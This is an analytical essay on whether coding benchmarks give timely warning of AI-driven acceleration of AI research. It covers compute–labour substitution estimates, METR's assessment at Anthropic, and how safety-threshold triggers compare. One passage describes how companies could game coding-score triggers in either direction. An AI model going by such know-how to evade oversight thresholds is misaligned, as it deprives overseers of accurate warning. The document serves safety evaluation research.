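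A ceiling would also change what happens after AI takes over all the research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when progress could keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips. If σ is above 1, progress keeps accelerating when the AI workforce grows faster than new ideas get harder to find, which is the condition in Forethought's feedback loop. If σ is below 1, the extra workers eventually add almost nothing, so progress could keep accelerating only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that a constant team of human researchers would also have produced an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

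### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu also made the first attempt to estimate σ from AI companies' behaviour. They reasoned that when wages rise relative to the price of computing, a company that wants to keep its costs down will buy more computing power per employee. σ measures the size of that response, so if a 1% rise in relative wages leads to 2% more computing power per employee, σ is 2.

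They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got opposite results depending on how they measured computing power. When they measured it directly, σ was 2.58, so labour and computing power are good substitutes. When they counted how many experiments close to the size of the leading models a company could run, σ was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour and large experiments are perfect complements.

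The disagreement comes from changes in prices. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies moved their spending towards it, as they would if chips could replace people. But the leading models grew so fast that experiments on models nearly as large became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as they would if people could not replace the experiments.

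| Observations used | σ, computing power | σ, large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All, with chip prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The first column is less stable than the second, and in the last row it falls below 1. In that case the pace would have a ceiling, but with Greenblatt's weights the ceiling would be hundreds of times the starting pace, so it would make little practical difference.

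The stability of the second column is less reassuring than it looks, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computing. They relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs they were studying. An error of the same size in every year would not affect the estimates, but if the true ratio drifted over the decade, both could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong.

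Other problems affect both columns. The staff figures include people in sales and operations, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources. Companies also bought chips for reasons other than price, above all because they had learned that larger models work better. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

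They propose better ways to estimate σ. A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, though this would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour instead would be cheaper. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both. If managers said that doubling either input alone would add almost nothing, σ would be close to zero.

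Other researchers have had to assume a value for σ. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. The figure comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, and describes how well research tasks can replace one another. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, AI progress keeps accelerating with fixed chips and staff, and knowing σ exactly would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty. σ is crucial for Whitfill and Wu because the bottleneck they study is chips, which AI cannot replace. Tadepalli studies tasks that only people can do at first but that AI can gradually take over. Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments, so the 49% does not account for a shortage of it.

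In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make the opposite assumption. In their model, better algorithms come from investment in computing power, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone. If they are right, even perfect coding ability would add little to AI progress without new chips.

### Innovations that pay off only at scale

The choice between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates depends largely on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. In a related argument about the final training run, Epoch AI argues that some innovations save a larger share of computing power in bigger models, so a company gets their full benefit only by training bigger models.

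Its main evidence is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compares the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. In a very small training run of 10^15 calculations, a modern transformer needs about 1/6 as much computing power as an LSTM to reach the same quality. In a run 30 times larger, it needs only 1/26 as much. If the trend continues up to 10^23 calculations, it needs less than 1/20,000 as much. Nearly all of this reduction comes from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

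Researchers usually measure software progress by how quickly it reduces the computing power needed for a given level of ability. If most of that reduction comes from using a few old ideas in ever larger training runs, then most of the measured progress is due to more computing power rather than new research. A company that automated its research but could not enlarge its training runs would not make that part of the progress.

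The evidence is thin. The paper's largest experiments used about 10^18 calculations, so the 20,000-fold figure depends on extending a trend to 100,000 times as many. The paper also did not test better training data, which Epoch AI thinks explains much of the progress. Models improved in the year before Epoch AI's analysis although training runs hardly grew, and better data explains that more easily than scale does.

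The effect on a feedback loop is unclear because two corrections to earlier studies point in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. Those studies mostly assumed that software becomes three times as efficient each year, but Epoch AI's best guess is about ten times, with a plausible range of two to 50. The higher rate would roughly double *r*, the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles, and make an explosion more likely. But if larger training runs produced much of that tenfold gain, research effort produced less of it, and *r* should come down again.

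Automated researchers might also get around the limit by finding designs that improve faster with scale than the transformer does, many small improvements that work at any size, or better data. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that the first two are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found more of them. It concludes that an explosion is less likely than the earlier studies implied, but still possible.

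Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating without extra staff or chips if each additional point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain per point since coding agents arrived is 9%, and rising. The 15% threshold assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency is worth as much as doubling training compute. If the value of an innovation depends on scale, that assumption is wrong, and the true threshold could be higher or lower.

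### More experiments from the same chips

Companies waste a lot of their R&D compute, so they get less useful experimenting done than the amount they own would suggest. Denain and Wu point out that chips stand idle during experiments while researchers wait between runs, deal with failed jobs or look for bugs. They assume that chips typically reach only 15% to 35% of their theoretical top speed even in the main stage of a final run, which companies organise carefully.

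Coding agents can reduce this waste by catching bugs early and keeping runs going, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed. They can also rewrite the low-level code that controls the chips. Whitfill and Wu cite the early example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI agent whose discoveries cut a language model's training time by 1%.

In Greenblatt's formula, these gains count as compute rather than labour, even though they come from better coding. A company with a 2.8-fold researcher uplift makes progress 1.8 times as fast. If its agents also get 30% more experiments out of the same chips, that rises to twice as fast. These gains matter even more if labour and chips are poor substitutes. With σ at 0.5, doubling the rate of progress through labour alone takes an 11-fold uplift, but a 2.8-fold uplift is enough if the company also gets about 50% more experiments from its chips. Kwa's 2.8 figure may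 already include some of these gains, since it counts code written for any purpose, so adding them to it could overstate the total.

These savings raise the limit that computing power places on experiments but do not remove it. Cunningham and colleagues observe that a program already using half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. The gains may also be uneven. If two necessary processes each take half of the computing time and agents make one ten times as efficient, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such improvements to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that AI has not improved limits it.

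Smaller experiments could save more computing power. If a company can predict the result of a full-sized run from one a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand experiments with the computing power of one full-sized run. But Whitfill and Wu show that such a fixed advantage does not affect whether progress hits a ceiling. To avoid a ceiling, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large runs from small ones, which is more a skill of experiment design than of coding.

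Choosing better experiments also saves chips, since doubling the hit rate halves the number of runs needed. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that this is the only way an automated researcher could have an unlimited effect while chips are scarce. Each experiment the automated researcher proposes replaces one a person would have run, so if its ideas are no better than the best researcher's, the company gains nothing from running even one copy. This argument overlooks that an AI can also help run other people's experiments with less computing power, but it is a good reason to expect the largest gains from research taste.

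Running agents also takes chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share was probably tiny, but growth at that rate cannot continue for long without taking chips away from experiments. Agents are becoming more efficient, which partly offsets their growing demand for chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

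### Erdil's scepticism

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher who co-founded the automation company Mechanize, is among the best-known sceptics of a sudden take-off. In the November 2026 debate hosted by Patel, Erdil gave a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

Erdil still expects substantial progress in AI, with models in 2027 able to beat any game on Steam, a large online shop for video games, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. The forecast is also earlier than Erdil's previous one. In an interview with Patel soon after founding Mechanize, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu discussed a forecast that human-level AI was still about three decades away.

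Erdil's published research is consistent with doubts about a software explosion. Erdil led the work on GATE, which treats research tasks as complements, with an elasticity of 0.61. Erdil also produced the computer-chess estimate of *r* with Besiroglu and another colleague. That value is too low to sustain a feedback loop, but their results for other fields were mixed.

Kokotajlo, who put the chance above 50%, expects superintelligence in 2027. Both thought their probabilities did not differ hugely, and agreed that either is high enough for society to need a serious plan.

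A more specific objection to a low elasticity is that it implies today's researchers happen to work at just the speed beyond which extra speed helps much less. Suppose the elasticity is 0.61. With Greenblatt's weights, if everyone at an AI company worked at a tenth of their normal speed, progress would fall to about a fifth of its previous pace. If everyone worked ten times as fast, it would rise to only 2.4 times that pace. This would be a strange coincidence if companies didn't choose how many people to hire and how many chips to buy, but those choices could explain it. A company with too few researchers to keep its chips busy would hire more, so labour and chips should usually be roughly in balance, and speeding up only the labour upsets that balance.

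### The same model in a company with more chips

The fifth premise holds for modest gains. Unless labour and chips are nearly perfect complements, a researcher uplift of 2.8 makes progress noticeably faster. Some coding improvements also increase the useful supply of computing power. The premise is unproven for the very large gains in *AI 2027*, which would need either a high elasticity of substitution between labour and chips or a steady supply of new chips.

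A safeguard trigger based only on coding ability leaves out how much computing power a company has for experiments. Two hypothetical companies have the same researchers and the same coding model, which gives both a 2.8-fold uplift, but the larger company has four times as many chips. The table shows their pace of progress, with the smaller company's pace before coding agents set to 1.

| σ | Smaller company, before and after | Larger company, before and after | Gain from coding agents at the larger company |
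|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 → 1.6 | 1.5 → 3.3 | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 1 → 1.8 | 1.9 → 3.3 | 1.8 times |
| 2.58 | 1 → 1.9 | 2.2 → 3.3 | 1.5 times |

Whatever the elasticity, the larger company ends up progressing much faster, so its safeguards have less time to catch up. If chips are the bottleneck, it also gains proportionally more from the same model, because its researchers have spare computing power to test their extra ideas. A coding score that is a sensible trigger for the larger company might therefore be a false alarm at the smaller one. For the same reason, thieves with few chips who stole the model could not use it to advance AI research nearly as fast as the company that trained it, though they could still use it for hacking.

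The danger can also grow while the model stays the same. A company that opens a new data centre gets more progress from its existing coding agents, although their scores do not change. Kwa describes a case where computing power grows eightfold over two years and researcher uplift reaches 3.5. Progress would then be about five times as fast as with the original staff and chips, but AI would account for only a doubling. On Kwa's reading, Anthropic's threshold counts only the part due to AI, so the company would only just reach it.

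## Measuring the acceleration of AI research directly

A company can measure the acceleration of AI progress directly instead of estimating how coding skill, judgement and chips combine to produce it. If progress has sped up because of AI, the hazard is already appearing, whichever skill is responsible. Anthropic based its threshold for automated R&D on this measure, and on 10 November 2026 it said that it had met the threshold. METR had just spent eleven weeks inside the company measuring the same thing. Anthropic's announcement and METR's measurements allow a first check on whether coding tests gave warning in time.

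### What doubling the pace means

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' worth of normal progress in one year. Its example is a company that triples both its training compute and its algorithmic efficiency each year, so its effective compute grows ninefold annually. Two years at that pace would multiply effective compute by 81 (9 × 9), so doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold gain.

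Doubling the overall pace of progress would take more than doubling researchers' productivity. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, together they give a 9-fold gain, so doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain. If training compute still only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to improve 27-fold. That is three triplings in a year instead of one, so software must improve three times as fast. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so even tripling their productivity would probably not achieve this.

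Any claim of acceleration also needs a baseline. Anthropic compares its current pace of progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest pace it sustained over at least three generations of models before it had such help. The current pace must be double both. The second comparison makes it harder to mistake recovery from a slow year for real acceleration.

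### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises it. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR put the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff into the project. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

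METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and said it would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

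When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. The first is that the scores of earlier Anthropic models may have understated their ability, in which case part of the later rise is only catching up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had raised a similar possibility in the spring, noting that Anthropic had previously lagged on Epoch AI's index. The second is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the combined figure a poor guide to Anthropic's real progress.

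Outsiders could hardly have found the acceleration themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of unreleased models make it untenable to claim that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and no change in the pace before or after it. Anyone who looked only at released models could argue exactly that. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

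The index has some of the same weaknesses as coding tests. It consists largely of tasks with clear answers, and METR was unsure how closely the scores track real-world ability. A company that trains its models mainly on such tasks could make the index rise faster without a similar gain in judgement. Many of the benchmarks are also nearly saturated. A doubled slope means progress is twice as fast only if each point on the scale represents the same amount of progress, which is hard to check near the top.

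METR says it saw stronger evidence but could not publish it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that it had relied on redacted material. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

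Some circumstances also affect how far the assessment can be trusted. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also admitted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

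Despite the acceleration, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers told METR that they saw "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon. If METR is right about the pace, progress at a leading company can become roughly twice as fast while people still direct the crucial work. A safety framework with a threshold set at AI replacing researchers would miss this. The doubling also gives some support to the idea that excellent engineering combined with human taste is enough for a large acceleration, though AI at Anthropic does more than write code.

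### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI had since become the main reason it was continuing. Anthropic redacted the reasons for that last judgement.

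If AI did double the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more by working backwards from that doubling. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

The first step is the one in Anthropic's example. Software is only one source of progress, so it has to improve more than twice as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Cotra estimates that it has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

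The second step accounts for the computing power that experiments need. Cotra assumes that labour and this computing power matter about equally, so the rate at which software improves depends on the square root of each. With no extra chips, labour must then rise by the square of the acceleration, which gives an uplift of 4 to 9. Greenblatt's formula, which gives labour slightly more weight, would give an uplift of 3.5 to 7.4.

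The last step accounts for improvements becoming harder to find. Suppose software has to improve twice as fast, which takes an uplift of 4 at first, and that keeping up the old pace required total research effort to grow 1.5-fold each year. At twice the pace, researchers use up two years' worth of easy improvements in one, so effort has to grow by 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25-fold. Hiring and new chips supply the usual factor of 1.5, and AI must supply another. Labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or 2.25-fold, so the uplift must grow from 4 to 9 within a year to hold the new pace.

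Cotra's own estimate is an uplift of around 10 after several months of faster progress, as if every researcher had ten days for each day that passes outside the company. The true figure could be much higher or lower.

Anthropic's staff informally report about a 12-fold uplift from its internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. This agreement is weak support, because METR has repeatedly found in trials and surveys that people overestimate how much AI helps them. A tenfold uplift is also far above the 1.5-fold to 3-fold uplift that seemed reasonable for coding agents in mid-2026. Newer internal models and AI's help with work other than coding could explain part of the difference, but such a large rise in a few months would be remarkable.

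Cotra also considers the possibility that progress compounds, with each improvement in AI speeding up the researchers who make the next one. Simple extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd reached somewhat later dates by extending the trend in Anthropic's internal data on AI's role in research. Todd projected that Claude would lead that research by mid-2027 and come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. None of this shows that the acceleration will compound. That depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find and on the supply of chips.

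### How much came from extra chips

Cotra's calculation assumes that computing power for experiments kept growing at its old rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this is unlikely. Once AI makes researchers more productive, each of them can use more chips well, so a company has a strong incentive to provide them. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause of the acceleration, but its public findings do not rule out faster growth in R&D compute.

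Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula. If AI multiplies labour and the company multiplies its R&D compute by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting acceleration and compute for 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary of the argument, reports that applying this split to METR's 80% reduces AI's direct contribution to 44% of the acceleration. R&D compute accounts for 36%, and the remaining 20% is unexplained by the model.

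On this argument, Cotra's figure would also be much lower. In the example above, the uplift had to rise from 4 to 9 because labour had to do all the extra work. If the company had increased its R&D compute in step with the uplift, an uplift of 2 would have been enough at the start and 3 after a year. These values are close to the estimates for mid-2026, but the company would need three times as many chips for experiments as under the old trend.

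Barlark quotes Anthropic researchers whose comments fit this account. One said people could "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked. Another said they were "no longer bottlenecked on code", only on ideas and computing power. Researchers in that position would naturally ask for more chips.

The weak point is the assumption that every additional chip costs the same. Anthropic has to buy each chip or take it from training or from customers, and the cost probably rises as it takes more. If the cost rises steeply, the company will add fewer chips and AI's share of the credit will be larger. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of an additional chip rose about 2.5-fold each time the number of chips doubled. If labour and chips are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold.

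Another possibility is that Anthropic was slow to reallocate its chips. For this to explain an 80% share for AI, the company would have to have made less than a third of the optimal adjustment after a year. Tadepalli would find this shocking, because leading AI companies pay close attention to how they allocate computing power. METR's figure could also be right if labour mattered far more than chips, with a split of about 90 to 10. However, Epoch AI estimates that companies spend less on staff than on R&D compute, and they would be unlikely to spend so much on an input that contributed so little.

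Public data don't establish how much R&D compute Anthropic added. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* covers the company's total spending, including spending on serving customers. Steady fourfold annual growth would not cause an acceleration, because it already contributed to the earlier pace of progress. Tadepalli's argument requires compute for experiments to have grown faster than before. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies disclose how they allocate compute, how much AI research AI itself performs, and how well they oversee their agents. Regular figures on compute allocation would help resolve this dispute.

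Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. Tadepalli says Anthropic gave researchers more chips because AI had made those chips more useful. Without AI it would have added fewer, so in one sense AI also caused the part of the acceleration that came from the extra chips. But limiting the company's R&D compute would have prevented that part even with the same models, so Tadepalli thinks the finding favours regulating R&D compute.

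The answer affects whether Anthropic had met its threshold. The policy requires a doubling that is plausibly due in substantial part to automation, rather than to factors such as more staff or computing power. If progress is twice as fast as before, METR's 80% means AI alone raised the pace by a factor of 1.8, while Tadepalli's 44% gives 1.44. METR's figure comfortably meets the requirement for a substantial contribution, but it is unclear whether Tadepalli's does. On Kwa's stricter reading, in which only the part due to AI counts, neither figure reaches a doubling.

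### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold met

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's opinions to argue that there was very little danger of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating R&D. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument. It judged the risk to be very low because of its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. Without that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion too.

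Much of Anthropic's case came from a survey of how employees used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing unhelpful, and that earlier research had shown that such questions are hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, METR thought the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. It recommended using evidence that would reveal a change sooner. Anthropic already had some evidence of this kind. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions that the company gave the reviewers unpublished results from its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

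By August, acceleration had become the main question. Anthropic said in its public risk report that month that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

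In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates, so nobody could have identified the day Anthropic crossed the threshold.

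*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three filings for Anthropic's public share offering, across which the company changed its position. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it might be about to meet the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall pace and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

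A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's tests and risks, that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements can both be true because the system card is about one model, while the filing is about where the company's research is heading, and the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

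Forecasts matter because benchmark scores arrive late. Researchers do the work, the company trains a model, testers measure it, and several more models have to follow before anyone can be confident that the trend has changed. By then, research may have been faster for months. A company that acts on a forecast can start earlier, but outsiders find a forecast much harder to check than a score. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and its redactions to METR's assessment included forecasts for future models.

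Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause. Its plan includes keeping complete records of important AI development work and using AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, regular alignment assessments and tougher internal attempts to get round its safeguards. Anthropic said in November that it was still working out the implications.

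### Whether coding tests gave warning

Coding tests did show signs of faster progress before Anthropic made its declaration. In its original study of time horizons, in March 2025, METR mentioned that they might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, compared with every seven months over the longer period. According to the online analysis *METR Time Horizons*, only six data points supported the faster rate. METR's 2026 update, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, found much faster growth than the original seven-month trend.

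More signs followed in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a time horizon of almost 12 hours. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimated that, as of 1 March, agents using public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on easy-to-check software tasks, assuming a good setup and a budget similar to the cost of a person doing the work. In April, Mythos Preview appeared to be ahead of the trend on autonomous coding tasks, as Todd observed.

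The table shows how long these signs came before 15 July, when METR thinks Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold, and before the company's declaration.

| Sign from coding | Date | Before 15 July 2026 | Before 10 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons may be growing faster | March 2025 | 16 months | 20 months |
| Time horizon of almost 12 hours | February 2026 | 5 months | 9 months |
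| A month or more on easily checked tasks | 1 March 2026 | 4½ months | 8 months |
| Mythos Preview ahead of trend | April 2026 | 3 months | 7 months |

A company that needed six months to strengthen its security would have finished before the declaration if it had acted on any of these signs, though with only a month to spare if it had waited for the last. If Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July, only the first sign came early enough, and it was by far the least certain. The acceleration began in October 2025, before most of the signs, but AI was probably not yet its main cause.

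These lead times also overstate the warning available, because the signs were chosen afterwards. In its report on GPT-5, METR had said in advance that a 40-hour time horizon would raise serious concern about a tenfold uplift. Published time horizons reached about 40 hours only in November 2026, just as Cotra was estimating a tenfold uplift at Anthropic. If Cotra is right, that threshold gave no warning. Anthropic's best models may have passed 40 hours months earlier, but nobody could have known, because from May METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

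A lower trigger would have worked better. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a model with a 12-hour horizon is about six months from 40 hours, which gives the company enough time to prepare if it starts immediately. Anthropic's old checkpoint, for two-to-eight-hour tasks, was even lower. Claude Opus 4 did not reach it in May 2025, five months before progress on Anthropic's index began to speed up.

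The early signs could also be explained without automated research. *METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of companies' computing power and they could no longer scale it up so quickly. Todd suggested that the jump with Mythos Preview might have come from chance or from an unusually large increase in training compute, which would bring future gains forward without speeding up later ones. Anthropic's June essay reported that horizons were doubling every four months and that the company's engineers were adding eight times as much code, but neither figure measured how much research had sped up.

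Even experts who followed coding closely underestimated the acceleration. Greenblatt, who had made Redwood Research's estimate of month-long tasks, expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in AI progress in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Someone could believe that agents were already doing very large programming jobs and still reasonably expect limits on research taste and chips to keep the overall effect small.

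The direct estimates rose too quickly to give much warning on their own. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before Mowshowitz wrote on 9 November, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.5 or more. A later card for one of its Haiku models gave about 1.7, and METR, whose data included more unreleased models, estimated 1.9. Part of that rise came from better information rather than faster progress. But a company that waited for a confident measurement of 2 before starting six months of security work would have started very late.

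Evidence from one company is not enough to show how reliable a coding trigger would be. METR has published no comparable measurement for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, whose models were also very good at programming. It is therefore unknown whether the same coding scores preceded a similar acceleration at those companies, or whether a coding trigger would have raised a false alarm.

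## Comparing coding-based triggers with the alternatives

Coding tests gave some warning of the acceleration at Anthropic, but a company could instead set its threshold at the point where models succeed at whole research tasks, or where its own progress speeds up. Waiting longer would give the company better evidence but less time to act.

### Three triggers

A company can set a coding trigger by fixing a score on programming problems that a computer can mark, as Magic and Anthropic did in 2024. A trigger based on whole research tasks requires giving a model open questions and asking experts to grade the finished work, as Kirgis and colleagues did with two unpublished papers. The threshold might be the point where experts would accept half of the results. The third option is measured acceleration, in which the company compares its overall pace with a baseline and doesn't need to test any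 particular model.

| | Coding score | Whole research tasks | Measured acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time | Months, perhaps more than a year | Probably shorter, since judgement tends to come later | None, unless the company acts on a forecast |
| False alarms | Many | Fewer | Few in principle, but the measurement is imprecise |
| Missed dangers | Few, as long as research depends on programming | Speed-ups in which people still make the decisions | Whatever happens before the trend is visible |
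| Cost | Low | Moderate, mostly for experts' time | High |
| Outside checking | Easy for anyone with access to the model | Possible, with fresh questions and willing experts | Only with the company's cooperation |
| Ease of gaming | Easy | Harder, but the company may choose the questions and graders | The company may choose the baseline and the benchmarks |

A trigger based on whole research tasks would probably have missed the acceleration at Anthropic, even though such tasks look like a sensible compromise. People there still directed the most important work, and an agent that fails when it works alone can still help a team work much faster.

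A trigger based on measured acceleration would catch such a team, but late. METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed its threshold by mid-July, almost four months before the company said so. Measuring acceleration also takes a lot of work. Based on the figures in Bot Mutiny, METR's assessment took more than half a person-year, not counting the time of the Anthropic staff it interviewed. By contrast, METR can run a full time-horizon evaluation in a week or two.

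Outsiders can apply Anthropic's rule once someone publishes a measurement. Cotra compared METR's public findings with the policy's wording and concluded on 6 November that the company had already crossed the threshold, four days before Anthropic announced it.

Coding scores are the easiest to manipulate, in either direction. A company that trains its models to pass automated tests can raise their scores more than their usefulness, which causes false alarms. METR (2025) found that code that passes such tests may still fail a manual review. A company that wants to stay below the threshold can lower its models' scores by choosing harder problems or giving the models poor tools.

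Research tasks leave room for judgement about what counts as success. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to decide whether its agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and excludes uncertain cases. That is reasonable in a progress report, but if a threshold depended on the result, a small change in what counted as uncertain could determine whether the company crossed it.

A company can use more than one trigger. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence that starts by comparing a new model with older ones on benchmarks. Testers move to bottleneck assessments and simulations only if the new model is not clearly weaker than one already judged safe. For AI research, a coding score could come first and whole research tasks second. The company would also track its own pace of progress throughout, in case both tests missed something.

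### How often a coding bar would be wrong

Suppose a regulator tests twenty models for coding ability and follows each for a year. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Research speeds up sharply within a year | No sharp speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ten models above the coding bar | 3 | 7 |
| Ten models below the coding bar | 0 | 10 |

Three of the twenty models speed up research sharply, so a model picked at random has a 15% chance of doing so. A score above the bar raises that chance to 30%, and a score below it lowers the chance to zero. The bar is therefore better for ruling out danger than for confirming it. A company that applied its full safeguards to every model above the bar would do so needlessly for seven out of ten.

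Even a count of zero harmful models among the ten below the bar calls for some caution. If each had a one-in-four chance of speeding up research, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of them did. Current AI research depends on programming, which is a better reason to trust a low score.

False alarms do much less harm if crossing the bar only leads to closer testing. If these tests clear five of the seven harmless models and none of the three dangerous ones, the company applies full safeguards to five models, three of which are dangerous.

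A coding threshold is worth its false alarms only if safeguards take longer to build than the warning time a more accurate test would give. Suppose the three dangerous models pass the coding threshold four, eight and eleven months before research speeds up, and pass a test of whole research tasks one, three and five months before. The table shows the total months in which research has sped up but the safeguards are not ready.

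| Time needed to build safeguards | Unprotected months if work starts at the coding bar | Unprotected months if work starts at the research test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 2 | 9 |
| 12 months | 13 | 27 |

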